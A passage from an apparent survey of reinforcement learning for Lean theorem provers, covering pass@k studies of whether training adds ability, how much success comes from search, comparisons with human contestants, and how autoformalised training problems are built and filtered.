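The small gains from the last stage of training also understate what a checker's verdicts can contribute. Some of the example proofs used to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 before that stage came from expert iteration, in which Lean filtered out the model's failed proofs. The rise from 29.7% to 50.4% on miniF2F therefore includes some learning from pass-or-fail verdicts, mixed with learning from human proofs and another model's explanations. The last stage's gain of 1.2 points is a low estimate of what the verdicts contributed, while the total gain of 21.9 points is far too high. Expert iteration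 also needs some successful proofs to start from, and the base model could already prove nearly a third of the problems.

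## Whether training adds ability or concentrates what was there

A prover that scores higher after reinforcement learning may have learned to prove new theorems, or it may only have become more likely to find proofs it could already produce, which researchers call sharpening. To tell the two apart, they give the trained model and its starting model the same problems and compare pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, as k grows. If training only sharpened the model, the starting model should catch up given enough attempts.

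Suppose a starting model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems. After training, it has a 50% chance on 80 of them and no chance on the other 20. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 40% on average and the starting model 2%. With about 80 attempts, both solve about 80%. With 256 attempts, the starting model solves 99%, while the trained model still solves 80%. Training made this model far more useful when only a few attempts are possible, but it narrowed the range of problems the model can solve.

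### Starting models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in many models. They mostly tested informal mathematics, where a program checks only the final answer, and coding, where a program runs tests on the code. They included some problems with images but no formal proofs. For mathematics they used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and several versions of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model family, with 7 to 32 billion.

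The trained models led when each model had only a few attempts per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest starting model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256).

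Lucky guesses could produce such a result. Answers on the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. In a set of school word problems, the starting model had solved 25 questions in fewer than 5% of its attempts at each. For 24 of them, at least one attempt had sound reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, they found sound reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. These samples are small, but they suggest that guessing explains little of the starting models' success.

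The test can also detect a real expansion of ability. Another model, trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, stayed well ahead of its starting model as k grew, which did not happen when models learned from a reward.

### The same test with Lean proofs

A lucky guess at the answer can't pass Lean's check, so formal proof is a cleaner test. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) started with the version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 from before its reinforcement learning. They trained it with GRPO on 9,600 theorems, mostly from Lean Workbook, a collection that software had translated from ordinary language. The Lean Workbook theorems they chose were ones an earlier system had proved after a search that took a great deal of computation. The model went through the training set once, making 32 attempts at each theorem. The researchers then tested it on 200 theorems they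 had held back, allowing up to 512 attempts at each.

GRPO substantially raised the scores for 1 to 16 attempts. The gain shrank as the number of attempts grew further, and at the largest numbers the trained model did worse than its starting model.

To improve results at large k, training has to make rare proofs more likely. At k = 512, the proofs that matter most are those that turn up about once in 512 attempts. Suppose training raises the model's chance of proving each theorem by a fifth. For a theorem that it proves half the time, this adds 10 points to pass@1 but leaves pass@512 at almost 100%. For a theorem that it proves once in 512 attempts, pass@1 rises by only 0.04 points, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%.

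He and colleagues checked whether GRPO made such proofs more likely. For the first 800 training theorems, they ranked the accepted proofs by their probability under the starting model, then checked which had become more probable by the end of training. Training had usually raised the probability of proofs that were already likely, but almost never that of the least likely ones. They call this "rank bias". Because GRPO's formula gives every accepted proof in a group the same advantage, they suspect the bias is a side effect of how the optimiser updates the model.

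Their main remedy is an "unlikeliness reward", which pays more for rare proofs:

r = R · (1 − 0.25 · (G − rank) / G).

Here R is Lean's verdict, 1 or 0, and G is the number of attempts in the group. The most probable attempt has rank 0. If Lean accepts them, the most probable attempt in a group of 32 earns 0.75 and the least probable earns 0.99. A rejected attempt earns 0. On an easy theorem, this can make a valid proof less likely after training. For example, if Lean accepts 31 of the 32 attempts, the average reward is about 0.84, so the most probable proof scores below average.

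The second remedy is to update the model several times on each batch of attempts. GRPO stops raising a proof's probability once that probability has grown by a set proportion within a batch, so the later updates act mainly on proofs that the first update did little to make more probable. Each extra update added about 70 seconds to a batch that otherwise took about 190.

The table gives the number of training theorems that each version proved in 32 attempts. Each theorem came up only once in training, so the model made these attempts before it had trained on that theorem.

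| Version | Theorems proved out of 9,600 |
|---|---|
| Starting model, with no further training | 7,707 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| Three updates per batch | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward and two updates per batch | 8,065 |

The last four versions also had a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model. On its own, this penalty prevented the decline at large k but did not substantially improve scores. The unlikeliness reward did much better at large k but slightly worse with one or two attempts.

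He and colleagues then trained the version with both remedies on 11,000 theorems, including harder ones. With 128 attempts, it proved 88.8% of the held-out theorems, compared with 83.1% for the starting model. On miniF2F the gain was much smaller, from 49.2% to 50.6%. DeepSeek's own version, trained with ordinary GRPO, scored 87.5% on the held-out theorems and 51.2% on miniF2F. So ordinary training doesn't always make a prover worse than its starting model, at least up to 128 attempts. But DeepSeek had not released its training theorems, and they may have included some of the held-out ones.

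Lean gave only pass-or-fail verdicts in every version, so that kind of signal doesn't by itself limit a prover to sharpening. Much depends on how the training algorithm uses rare successes. It still needs some, though. When all 32 attempts at a theorem failed, there was no correct proof for the unlikeliness reward to apply to.

Another Lean prover, *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025), showed a similar pattern when it wrote proofs without correcting them. More reinforcement learning kept raising pass@1, while pass@32 levelled off. When the prover could correct its proofs, however, pass@32 kept rising too. The paper attributes this to earlier training having included few good examples of correction. Reinforcement learning may therefore have added more where the starting model was less well prepared.

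### Training that reaches unsolved problems

Two studies from 2026 used different methods on informal problems, and both report that reinforcement learning can give a model abilities it lacked before training.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a curriculum that tracks the limit of a model's ability. In each of three rounds, they gave the model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those it could barely solve or narrowly failed to solve. They picked 20 of these, had a teacher model write careful solutions, and trained the model briefly on the solutions. They then trained it with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

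The experiment covered five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. The test problems were two years of the AIME and 500 problems from MATH. The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, the curriculum versions solved 226 of the 538 problems that the starting versions had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

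Luck could explain some of the 226. If a problem's true chance of success is 1 in 256, the starting model will miss it in 256 attempts 37% of the time, and might solve it on a second run without training. But luck would move about as many problems in the other direction, and the totals imply that only 38 went from solved to unsolved, so the gain is probably real. It is harder to tell what caused the gain, because the main comparison has no version that received only the teacher's solutions, and learning from a teacher is what expanded a model's range in Yue and colleagues' test. And with Qwen3-8B, ordinary training reached a higher pass@256 than the curriculum on two of the three benchmarks.

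In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment without a teacher. They invented four kinds of symbolic arithmetic that the models were unlikely to have seen. In one, the model combines two groups of three letters by adding the alphabet positions of matching letters, counting from A = 0 and starting again after Z. For example, A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The 12,800 training problems each had one operation, while the 800 test problems had two to five.

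Before training with GRPO, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families failed some test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of these problems at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on that 22.6% was 60%.

The explanation is the same compounding that makes a twenty-step proof sensitive to small improvements in each step. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes five steps in a row 0.24% of the time. At 70% per step, it completes all five 17% of the time. Training only made the model more reliable at steps it could already take, but whole solutions went from very rare to fairly common.

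Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. A model with a 0.24% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will probably fail 128 times in a row, so Wang and colleagues would class the problem as beyond it. Over 1,000 attempts, the same model has a 91% chance of succeeding at least once, so Yue and colleagues, who allowed up to 1,024, would probably have classed the problem as solvable.

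There was also a price. The Llama and Gemma models became worse at some single operations that they had already mastered.

### Gains and losses over the course of training

If training makes some problems solvable and others unsolvable, the result of the test depends on when researchers stop training and what they average over. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed Qwen2.5-Math-7B through 20 passes over about 7,500 training problems. Some test problems that the starting model had failed 256 times became solvable, mostly early in training, but a larger number stopped being solvable as training continued. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two fairly hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

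They argue that most of the training did nothing to raise pass@256. The model made eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeded, the model's chance of solving that problem on a given attempt was probably around one in eight, so 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. Pass@256 could improve only on problems where all eight attempts failed. Training on these alone raised it above the starting model's on the harder benchmarks. Under GRPO, the model would have learned nothing from these problems, so the researchers gave each failure a reward of −1, which makes the failed attempts less likely and everything else slightly more likely.

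This argument treats each problem separately. Wang and colleagues' experiment is a counterexample to its most general form, because practice on single operations a model can already do sometimes lets it solve longer problems it couldn't solve before.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues also found in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) that the difficulty of training problems matters. They sorted the problems by how often Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved them and trained separate versions of the model on easy problems, hard problems and the full set.

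| Training problems | Pass@128 on OlympiadBench | Pass@128 on Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% |
| Full set | 67.9% | 48.8% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% |

The model trained on hard problems was the only trained model to beat the starting model on OlympiadBench, and it lost the least on Minerva. When Nguyen and colleagues continued this training from 512 steps to 2,048, overall pass@128 declined because the model forgot easier problems, but it rose steadily on problems the starting model had never solved. A single average can hide both effects, since it falls if the starting model could already solve most of the test problems and rises if most are new to it.

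Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, expect the opposite order, with the range of solvable problems shrinking early and growing later. In their analysis, training changes each option's score in proportion to how likely the model already is to choose it. Common options therefore improve first, and rare ones start to catch up only when the common ones are close to their ceiling. But in their worked example the rare option earns a higher reward than the common one, whereas Lean gives every valid proof the same reward. The analysis therefore may not apply to provers, and the longer runs by Chen's and Nguyen's teams mostly showed the opposite pattern.

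Yao and colleagues also tried learning only from the attempts that scored below their group's average. On the 2025 AIME, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@256 from 46.7% to 66.7%, or from 14 to 20 of the 30 problems, while ordinary GRPO left it unchanged. Chen and colleagues tested the same starting model on the same problems, also with 256 attempts, and it solved 16. Their more lenient grading may explain the difference, but a gap of two or three problems on this test means little.

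These studies differ on timing, but they agree that which problems and attempts a model learns from can change the result. None of the studies of how training progresses used Lean.

### What pass@k leaves out

Taken literally, the sharpening view can't be wrong. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with enough attempts any starting model would prove every provable theorem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the test is meaningless when k, the number of attempts, is astronomically large. They reply that their starting models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. This is a good defence of their results, but it limits the conclusion to problems that the starting models could already solve in a practical number of attempts.

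Beyond that range, the difference between raising a probability and adding an ability matters much less in practice. Suppose training raises the chance of proving a theorem from one in a billion to one in ten. At one attempt per second, the average wait falls from about 32 years to ten seconds. Calling this sharpening would imply that someone typing at random can already prove the theorem, because random typing also has some chance of producing a proof.

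The results also depend on how researchers sample from the model. Yue's and Chen's teams both used a common setting that, at each point in the text, keeps only the most likely options that together hold 95% of the probability. A solution that needs an excluded option can never appear, no matter how large k is, even though the model gives that solution some probability.

Results also depend on the prompt. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) reports that a prover solved no more theorems with 64 ordinary attempts than with 32. When the prompts included different proof outlines, it kept finding new proofs as the number of attempts grew. A flat pass@k curve may therefore mean that a model keeps trying the same approach, rather than that it has reached the limit of what it can prove. However, the outlines supply a little of the mathematics, and irrelevant comments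 in the prompt made the results worse.

*Goedel-Prover-V2* reports that averaging the trained model's parameters with those of an earlier version lowered pass@1, but the right mixture raised pass@32. Some of the apparent loss of ability at large k may therefore be a loss of variety in the model's outputs, which is easier to restore.

### What would count as new ability in a prover

A more convincing test would use theorems that neither the starting model nor the trained model saw in training, and would give the starting model 100,000 attempts at each, with varied prompts and sampling settings. If the starting model never proves a theorem, its chance of success per attempt is probably below 3 in 100,000. If the trained model then proves the same theorem in one of every ten attempts, training has probably made success over 3,000 times more likely. This improvement can be credited to the reward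 only if the training included no proofs from a stronger model. The trained model should also gain the ability to prove more theorems than it loses, and the gains should recur in a fresh set of attempts.

The experiment by He and colleagues comes closest to this, with held-out theorems and no teacher, but it stopped at 512 attempts. It also tested only the last stage of training, and the starting model had already benefited from Lean's feedback through expert iteration. To measure the full effect of that feedback, researchers would have to compare the final prover with a model from before any of it.

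A prover that passed the test might have become slightly more reliable at each of many familiar steps, as in Wang and colleagues' arithmetic, or it might have learned to write something that the starting model practically never wrote. Researchers with access to both the starting and trained models can check which happened by calculating the probability each assigns to the decisive expression, which was ab + 1 in the 2024 Olympiad problem about greatest common divisors. If the starting model already wrote that expression once in 20 attempts, training mainly had to make the rest of the proof reliable, but if it wrote it once in a billion, training would have made a previously inaccessible idea available.

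## How much of the success comes from search

Training changes what a prover is likely to write. During search, the prover uses those probabilities to generate many candidates for a particular problem, checking them in Lean until one works or the computing budget runs out. A weak model with a huge budget can match a strong model with a small one, so a score alone isn't enough to tell how much the model has learned. A prover can use extra computation to start again from scratch, explore a tree of partial proofs, or continue training on the problem itself.

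### Starting again from scratch

In repeated sampling, the model writes a complete proof and Lean checks it. If the proof fails, the model writes another without using anything from earlier attempts. Ren and colleagues measured how many problems in the test half of miniF2F DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solves this way.

| Attempts per problem | 671 billion parameters, reasoning first | 671 billion, proof only | 7 billion, reasoning first |
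|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9% | 59.5% | 58.6% |
| 32 | 82.4% | 73.8% | 75.6% |
| 1,024 | 86.6% | 76.7% | 79.9% |
| 8,192 | 88.9% | 78.3% | 82.0% |

When the large model reasons first, each doubling of attempts from 1 to 32 adds about 4 percentage points to its success rate on average. Beyond 32, each doubling adds less than 1 point. If the model had the same 61.9% chance on every problem, five attempts would solve 99% of them. The actual gains shrink because the model proves many problems almost every time and some almost never.

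Written reasoning can replace many attempts. The large model scores 4 points higher with written reasoning and 32 attempts than with no reasoning and 8,192 attempts, and it produces about 216,000 tokens per problem instead of about 6.2 million.

Extra attempts matter more on harder problems. On PutnamBench, the large model solved 22 of 658 problems with 32 attempts at each and 49 with 1,024. In *OProver* (2026), a study of another Lean prover, the gains from each doubling of the number of attempts shrank quickly on miniF2F but more slowly on PutnamBench, where far more problems were still unsolved.

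Attempts also need to differ from each other. In *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 solved 42 miniF2F problems with 64 ordinary attempts per problem, and 55 with 16 attempts per problem that used varied opening tactics and hints. Almost all the net gain came from problems that other provers solve routinely, and none came from problems that no other prover solved. Both totals are far below what other researchers report for this model, so the comparison is more informative than the scores.

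Using a second model also adds variety to the proof attempts. The small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, writing proofs without reasoning, solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the large one missed. It often used two Mathlib tools for counting finite sets, neither of which appeared in the large model's proofs.

### Searching a tree of goals

Repeated sampling starts each proof attempt from scratch, even if the previous one failed only at its last step. A tree search gives Lean one tactic at a time, checks the resulting goals, and can return to any earlier point to try something else.

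When several tactics are available for a goal, only one has to work. But a tactic can split a goal into parts, and the prover then has to prove every part. Kripner and Straka give the example of proving that n × m = 0 exactly when n = 0 or m = 0. One approach is to split the proof into cases by whether each number is zero, which produces four goals. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) compares this to a two-player game, since a move is good only if it works against every reply.

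*Aristotle* (2025) describes how Harmonic's prover, which reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad, handles these splits. It picks the most promising tactic and then works on the hardest of the resulting goals, because proving the easy ones is pointless if the hardest can't be proved. It can also try to disprove a goal, which lets it abandon false ones.

Some goals have to be solved together. To prove 2 ≤ 5, a prover could look for a number m with 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5. Choosing m = 7 satisfies the first goal but makes the second impossible.

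### How NanoProof searches

NanoProof, Kripner and Straka's open counterpart to AlphaProof, uses a single network with a billion parameters for two jobs. As the actor, it proposes tactics. As the critic, it estimates the depth of the remaining proof, meaning the number of steps in its longest branch. Each round of search has three stages:

1. Starting from the theorem, the search follows promising branches to a goal it hasn't explored. It favors tactics that the actor considers likely and goals that the critic considers close to a proof, with a bonus for options it has rarely tried.
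2. The actor proposes six tactics for that goal. Lean runs them immediately, and the search discards any that fail.
3. The critic estimates the depth of the proof still needed for each new goal, and the search uses these estimates to update its view of every goal further up the tree.

A discovery deep in the search tree can change which first step looks best. As a simplified example, suppose tactic A splits a goal into two parts with estimated depths of 3 and 8. The proof needs both parts, so its estimated depth is that of the deeper part plus one for A itself, or 9. Tactic B produces a single goal with an estimated depth of 6, for a total of 7, so the search tries B first. If the search later finds that a single tactic proves the part estimated at 8, the total for A falls to 4, and A becomes the better choice.

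Much of the work in such a search is wasted. In one run, 18% of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal already on the same path. The actor also repeated itself in 32% of the sets of tactics it proposed, which left fewer to try. Forcing the tactics to begin differently raised the validation score by 2 points when the search had only 16 rounds.

After 45 hours of reinforcement learning, NanoProof solved 51.3% of the validation half of miniF2F with 256 rounds per problem, averaged over three training runs. It solved 50.8% of the test half with 16 attempts of 512 rounds each, or roughly 49,000 proposed tactics per problem. Kripner and Straka show scores from before reinforcement learning and at other search budgets only as curves on a graph. They also lacked the computing power for most ablations, which are experiments that remove one component to measure its contribution. NanoProof therefore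 shows more about how this kind of search works than about how much each part adds.

### Training on the problem itself

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof kept learning while it worked on each problem, a method called test-time reinforcement learning. Rute (2024) argued in *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, that this was probably a major reason for its success.

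Jason Rute argues that reinforcement learning wastes less effort than other methods because it changes the policy, so whatever one attempt discovers can improve all later attempts, including those that take a different approach. Independent attempts share nothing, so each can make the same mistake. A tree search shares the opening steps of a proof, but one branch may still struggle with the same kind of goal that an earlier branch did. Saving the results helps only when the two goals are equivalent, not merely similar.

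Easier variants are useful because the original problem may be too hard to provide any reward to learn from. Rute reports an interview in which DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli explained that AlphaProof first tried restricted versions of a problem, such as only even numbers or numbers below some limit. Kevin Lacker, another participant in the thread, compared this to a person trying a formula for n = 1, 2 and 3 before attempting the general case. Kohli also said that earlier approaches couldn't solve the Olympiad problems even with months of computing.

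Rute was writing before DeepMind had published the details, and he hoped for ablations. Harmonic later made a relevant comparison with its system Aristotle, which alternates between attempting a problem, along with lemmas (intermediate results) that might help, and retraining on the records of those attempts. Before the 2025 Olympiad, this process solved difficult problems that the original model had missed with the same search budget. That supports Rute's argument, although *Aristotle* doesn't say how many problems it solved this way or how much compute the retraining took.

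Test-time training can take a great deal of computation. According to Kripner and Straka, AlphaProof used 500 TPU-days of it per problem, where one TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day. The main reinforcement learning run took 80,000 TPU-days, the same amount as test-time training on 160 problems.

Test-time training also makes skill harder to separate from search. A model that learns a useful technique on its thousandth attempt has acquired a skill, but only because it had enough compute to make the earlier attempts.

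### Changing the training or the search

The 2018 experiment by Kaliszyk and colleagues is still one of the clearest ablations. With the same limit on steps, adding search to random choices nearly doubled the number of theorems proved, and adding learning doubled it again. Developers of recent provers usually change several things at once, but some of their comparisons are useful.

Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, tested whether a prover needs a critic at all. Their system, from ByteDance, uses best-first search, which always continues from the partial proof with the highest score. The score comes from the probabilities that the policy gave to the tactics so far:

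score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L^α.

Here L is the number of tactics, and α controls how much the search favors longer proofs. Without the division (α = 0), a proof with two tactics at 50% probability each scores −1.39, which beats the −2.23 of a proof with ten tactics at 80% each. With α = 0.5, the scores become −0.98 and −0.71, so the search continues the longer proof, in which each tactic was more likely.

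BFS-Prover reached 70.8% on miniF2F, compared with 65.9% and 68.4% for two provers that used critics. This shows that a good policy can do well with a very simple search, but it doesn't prove that critics are useless, because the underlying models and training data also differed. Increasing the number of searches per problem from 64 to 2,048 raised the score by only about 6 points, or 14 problems. Xin, Xi and colleagues conclude that more search alone may have fundamental limits.

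Better training added more. In *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL*, Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) kept best-first search and a 7-billion-parameter model but trained on about 3 million problems instead of 900,000 and selected the training data better. The combined score from many searches rose from 73.0% to 82.4%. A 32-billion-parameter version reached 86.1%, and adding Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to break theorems into subgoals raised that to 95.1%. This last gain reflects both search and Gemini's mathematical knowledge.

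Search also contributed to training. Each round ran about 10 million tree searches, and the model learned from the proofs they found, so part of its apparent skill on a test comes from that earlier search.

ByteDance's other family of provers shows a similar pattern on harder problems. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes three levels of effort. At the light setting, the model revises each proof up to 8 to 16 times using Lean's error messages. At the medium setting, it also works on difficult lemmas separately. At the heavy setting, it starts with about 5,000 conjectures about the problem and spends days trying to prove or disprove them, since some may help with the main proof.

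*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes the successor, an agent that proves one lemma at a time and decides when to call Lean. The table compares the two systems on PutnamBench. An H20-day is one Nvidia H20 chip running for a day.

| System | Budget per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-Prover, light | 1 to 2 hours | 201 of 657 |
| Seed-Prover, medium | 18 H20-days | 331 of 657 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, agent alone | 8 attempts of up to 8 rounds | 359 of 660 |
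| Seed-Prover 1.5, full system | 10 H20-days | 580 of 660 |

The new agent alone solved more problems than the old system's medium setting and used substantially less computation. Reinforcement learning also made its attempts shorter. The average number of calls to Lean and other tools fell from about 15 to 10, and the average length from 28,000 tokens to 17,000, while success on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. Here, training replaced some of the search. But the agent could also search Mathlib and run Python programs, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole improvement.

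The full system then solved 221 more problems by writing proofs in ordinary language, breaking them into lemmas and searching for a proof of each. So search was still necessary even with better training.

How a prover searches also matters, although there is less evidence for this. Seed-Prover proved one 2022 Olympiad problem at its light setting, which revises proofs and uses about as much compute as generating 64 to 256 complete proofs. Without revisions, it needed 8,192 attempts. This is only one problem, and *Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026) points out that the work on Seed-Prover, AlphaProof and Aristotle did not test whether repairing proofs generally works better than writing new ones with the same amount of compute.

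### Whether this is brute force

Even a search that tries 49,000 tactics on a school competition problem is selective. At each step, NanoProof's actor proposes six tactics out of more than 10¹¹² possible texts, since a tactic can be up to 24 tokens long and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens.

Nearly all of those texts are nonsense, so a fairer baseline is a program that tries a short list of useful tactics. One such program, which tried 17 tactics in a fixed order, proved 18% of the miniF2F test problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 59.5% with a single attempt per problem and no written reasoning.

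More computing power can't easily make up for poor guidance. *Monte Carlo Connection Prover* (Färber and Kaliszyk, 2016) observes that the search in conventional provers typically "blows up after several seconds", after which the chance of finding a proof falls exponentially. A learned policy makes longer searches worthwhile by keeping the number of branches manageable. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026) notes that Lean's feedback also helps, because its response to each tactic shows whether the step was valid and which goals remain, so a prover can adjust its next step instead of guessing.

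The objection is stronger for problems near the limit of what a prover can do. With one attempt per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proves 70% as many miniF2F problems as it does with 8,192. But on the harder PutnamBench, it solves fewer than half as many problems with 32 attempts as with 1,024. Seed-Prover solved three non-geometry problems before the deadline at the 2025 Olympiad, and two of them needed its heavy setting.

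A high score on the first attempt can also reflect search done during training. Rute raised this concern about the first DeepSeek-Prover, whose training problems may have included translations of the miniF2F test problems. If so, the model had already tried them repeatedly during training, and its score partly reflected those attempts. New competitions avoid this problem, but provers have usually relied on very extensive search in them.

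A single proof can also use brute force. One problem from the 1984 AIME defines f(n) as n − 3 when n is at least 1,000 and as f(f(n + 5)) when n is smaller, and asks for f(84). DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote out more than 2,000 lines of calculation, while the improved BFS-Prover used one tactic to do the repetitive work automatically. It isn't clear that the shorter proof took more insight.

### A fair comparison with contestants

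Seed-Prover's result at the 2025 Olympiad can't be compared fairly with a human contestant's, because Seed-Prover received the problems in a different form and had help with the answers. Human experts translated the problems into Lean, and another ByteDance model suggested answers where a problem asked for one. A contestant has to understand the wording and find the answer alone.

Time limits make a large difference. AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem in 2024. Seed-Prover 1.5 later solved five of the 2025 Olympiad problems, taking 16.5 hours, under a minute, 5 hours, 8 hours and 1 hour. Contestants get four and a half hours for each session of three problems. Even if the system had worked on all three at once, it would have finished only two of the five within that limit. One of those two was a geometry problem that a separate program solved.

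The system did better on the 2025 Putnam competition, where it solved 11 of the 12 problems within nine hours. Going by the reported times, it would have solved about six problems in the contest's two three-hour sessions if it had worked on each session's problems simultaneously, and at most four if it had worked on them one at a time, as a person does. Four complete solutions would earn 40 points, and the median score is usually zero.

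But a fair comparison would have to limit computation as well as time, because adding chips can shorten the time without making the model any better at mathematics. The Putnam run allowed up to 40 H20-days per problem, and using all of that within nine hours would take more than 100 chips. There is no obvious way to convert chip-days into hours of a student's thought. Energy use is one possible measure, but it would depend heavily on the efficiency of the hardware.

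Access to the checker is easier to equalise. Contestants can't find out whether a proof is correct before they hand it in, while a prover may check thousands of attempts in Lean. The organisers could give contestants access to Lean, which would help only those who know how to use it, or they could require the prover to submit one proof without checking it first. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 61.9% on miniF2F with one unchecked proof per problem, although the formal statements it was given included the answers.

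## Where the training problems come from

Training a prover requires a steady supply of formal statements to prove. The proof checker only grades proofs, and people have written far too few formal statements. Most developers therefore collect contest problems written in ordinary language and have a model translate them into Lean, which is called autoformalisation. Some also train models to invent problems. If invented problems worked as well as human ones, people would deserve less credit for what the provers can do.

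### From a website to a formal statement

To build the training set for the first DeepSeek-Prover model, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) scraped 869,659 problems from websites with high-school and undergraduate exercises, exams and competitions. Most were in algebra and number theory, because problems with explicit conditions and a clear goal are easier to translate into formal language than topics that need elaborate definitions.

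The starting model was bad at translating problems into formal statements, so it was first trained on matching pairs of informal and formal statements. GPT-4 had created these pairs by describing theorems from Mathlib in ordinary language. The model therefore learned translation from Mathlib theorems, even though the problems it later translated came from elsewhere.

Many of the translations were too simple to be worth proving. Xin and colleagues had the model rate each one from "excellent" to "poor" and discarded the two lowest grades. The criteria included relevance to current research and links with other fields, which seem odd for school exercises. Even so, a model trained on proofs of highly rated statements solved 42.6% of the miniF2F test problems with 128 attempts each, compared with 38.1% for one trained on the same amount of low-rated material.

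Other translations had contradictory assumptions. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a prover can earn the reward for such a statement while ignoring its conclusion. One translation assumed that z² = −1 for every complex number z, and concluded that a certain angle was 5π/3. To find these cases, the researchers replaced the conclusion with "False" and asked the model for a proof. If Lean accepted one, the assumptions contradicted each other and the statement was useless. This filter catches only the contradictions that the model finds.

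Another rejected translation shows how hard repairs can be. Its hypothesis was that the determinant of a matrix, −a + 25b − 11c, equals the same number D for all non-zero a, b and c, and its conclusion was that D² = 154. The hypothesis can't hold, because the determinant is 13 when all three variables are 1 and 12 when a changes to 2. Xin and colleagues suggest a correction in which D is the determinant for one particular choice of non-zero a, b and c. That version is also false, because setting all three to 1 gives D² = 169, not 154. The scraped problem had probably lost some information before the model translated it.

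After both filters, 712,073 statements remained. Xin and colleagues found that at least 20% were still incorrect.

### Why a bad translation can still be useful

A prover can learn from an unfaithful translation of a problem, because a proof or disproof of the mistranslated statement is still valid training data. Like AlphaProof, the first DeepSeek-Prover learned from disproofs of false statements as well as proofs of true ones. It searched for both at the same time and stopped when it found either.

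Still, mistakes waste training effort. A contradictory statement mainly gives the model practice in spotting contradictions, and a faulty statement that it can neither prove nor disprove uses up its full allowance of attempts. Some faults come from the original problems rather than the translation. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) examined 20 statements from Lean Workbook that their prover had failed to prove, and judged 16 to be accurate translations but only seven to be provable. At least nine were therefore accurate translations of problems that can't be proved as written, for instance because the original left out an assumption.

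AlphaProof used translation on a much larger scale. Nature Asia reported 80 million formal statements. If they all came from the system's million or so informal problems, each problem had about 80 formal versions on average, and the collection contained far fewer than 80 million separate ideas.

Xin and colleagues also measured how much translated problems help. Their base model solved 27.5% of the miniF2F test problems with 128 attempts. Training on Mathlib's proofs raised this to 31.2%, and training on proofs of translated problems raised it to 42.6%. The translated problems probably helped more because they resemble the test, whereas Mathlib mostly consists of general theory. Quantity doesn't explain the gap, although the translated set had thirteen times as much text. In another experiment, training on 100,000 of the translated proofs, roughly a sixth as much text as Mathlib, gave 37.7%,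 and increasing the number to 8 million added only 2.5 points.

Mathlib contributes more than this comparison suggests, because even the translated problems rely on its definitions. If Lean has no definition for an object, a translator has to write one to state a problem about it. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its post that AlphaProof would have been impossible without the people who built Lean and Mathlib.

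### Contamination

If the scraped problems resemble the test problems, some may be identical to them. Rute thought that DeepSeek's collection might cover all of miniF2F if it included the contest site Art of Problem Solving and the MATH dataset. The worry is reasonable, because 210 of the 244 test problems come from MATH or from well-known contests. When they describe the collection, Xin and colleagues mention careful data cleaning but not the removal of test problems. Nobody in the forum thread established whether the collection contained test problems, and Rute acknowledged that the worry might be too cynical.

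This kind of contamination gives the model extra attempts at a test problem during training, but the translated problem comes without a Lean proof, so the model still has to find one. The 120 billion tokens of mathematical text used to train the base model may also have included ordinary-language solutions to test problems. Removing the test problems from the reinforcement learning stage wouldn't undo that.

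Ren and colleagues kept the test half of miniF2F out of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's training data, but they also trained on several public collections of translated problems, which could contain reworded test problems.

### Problems made from other problems

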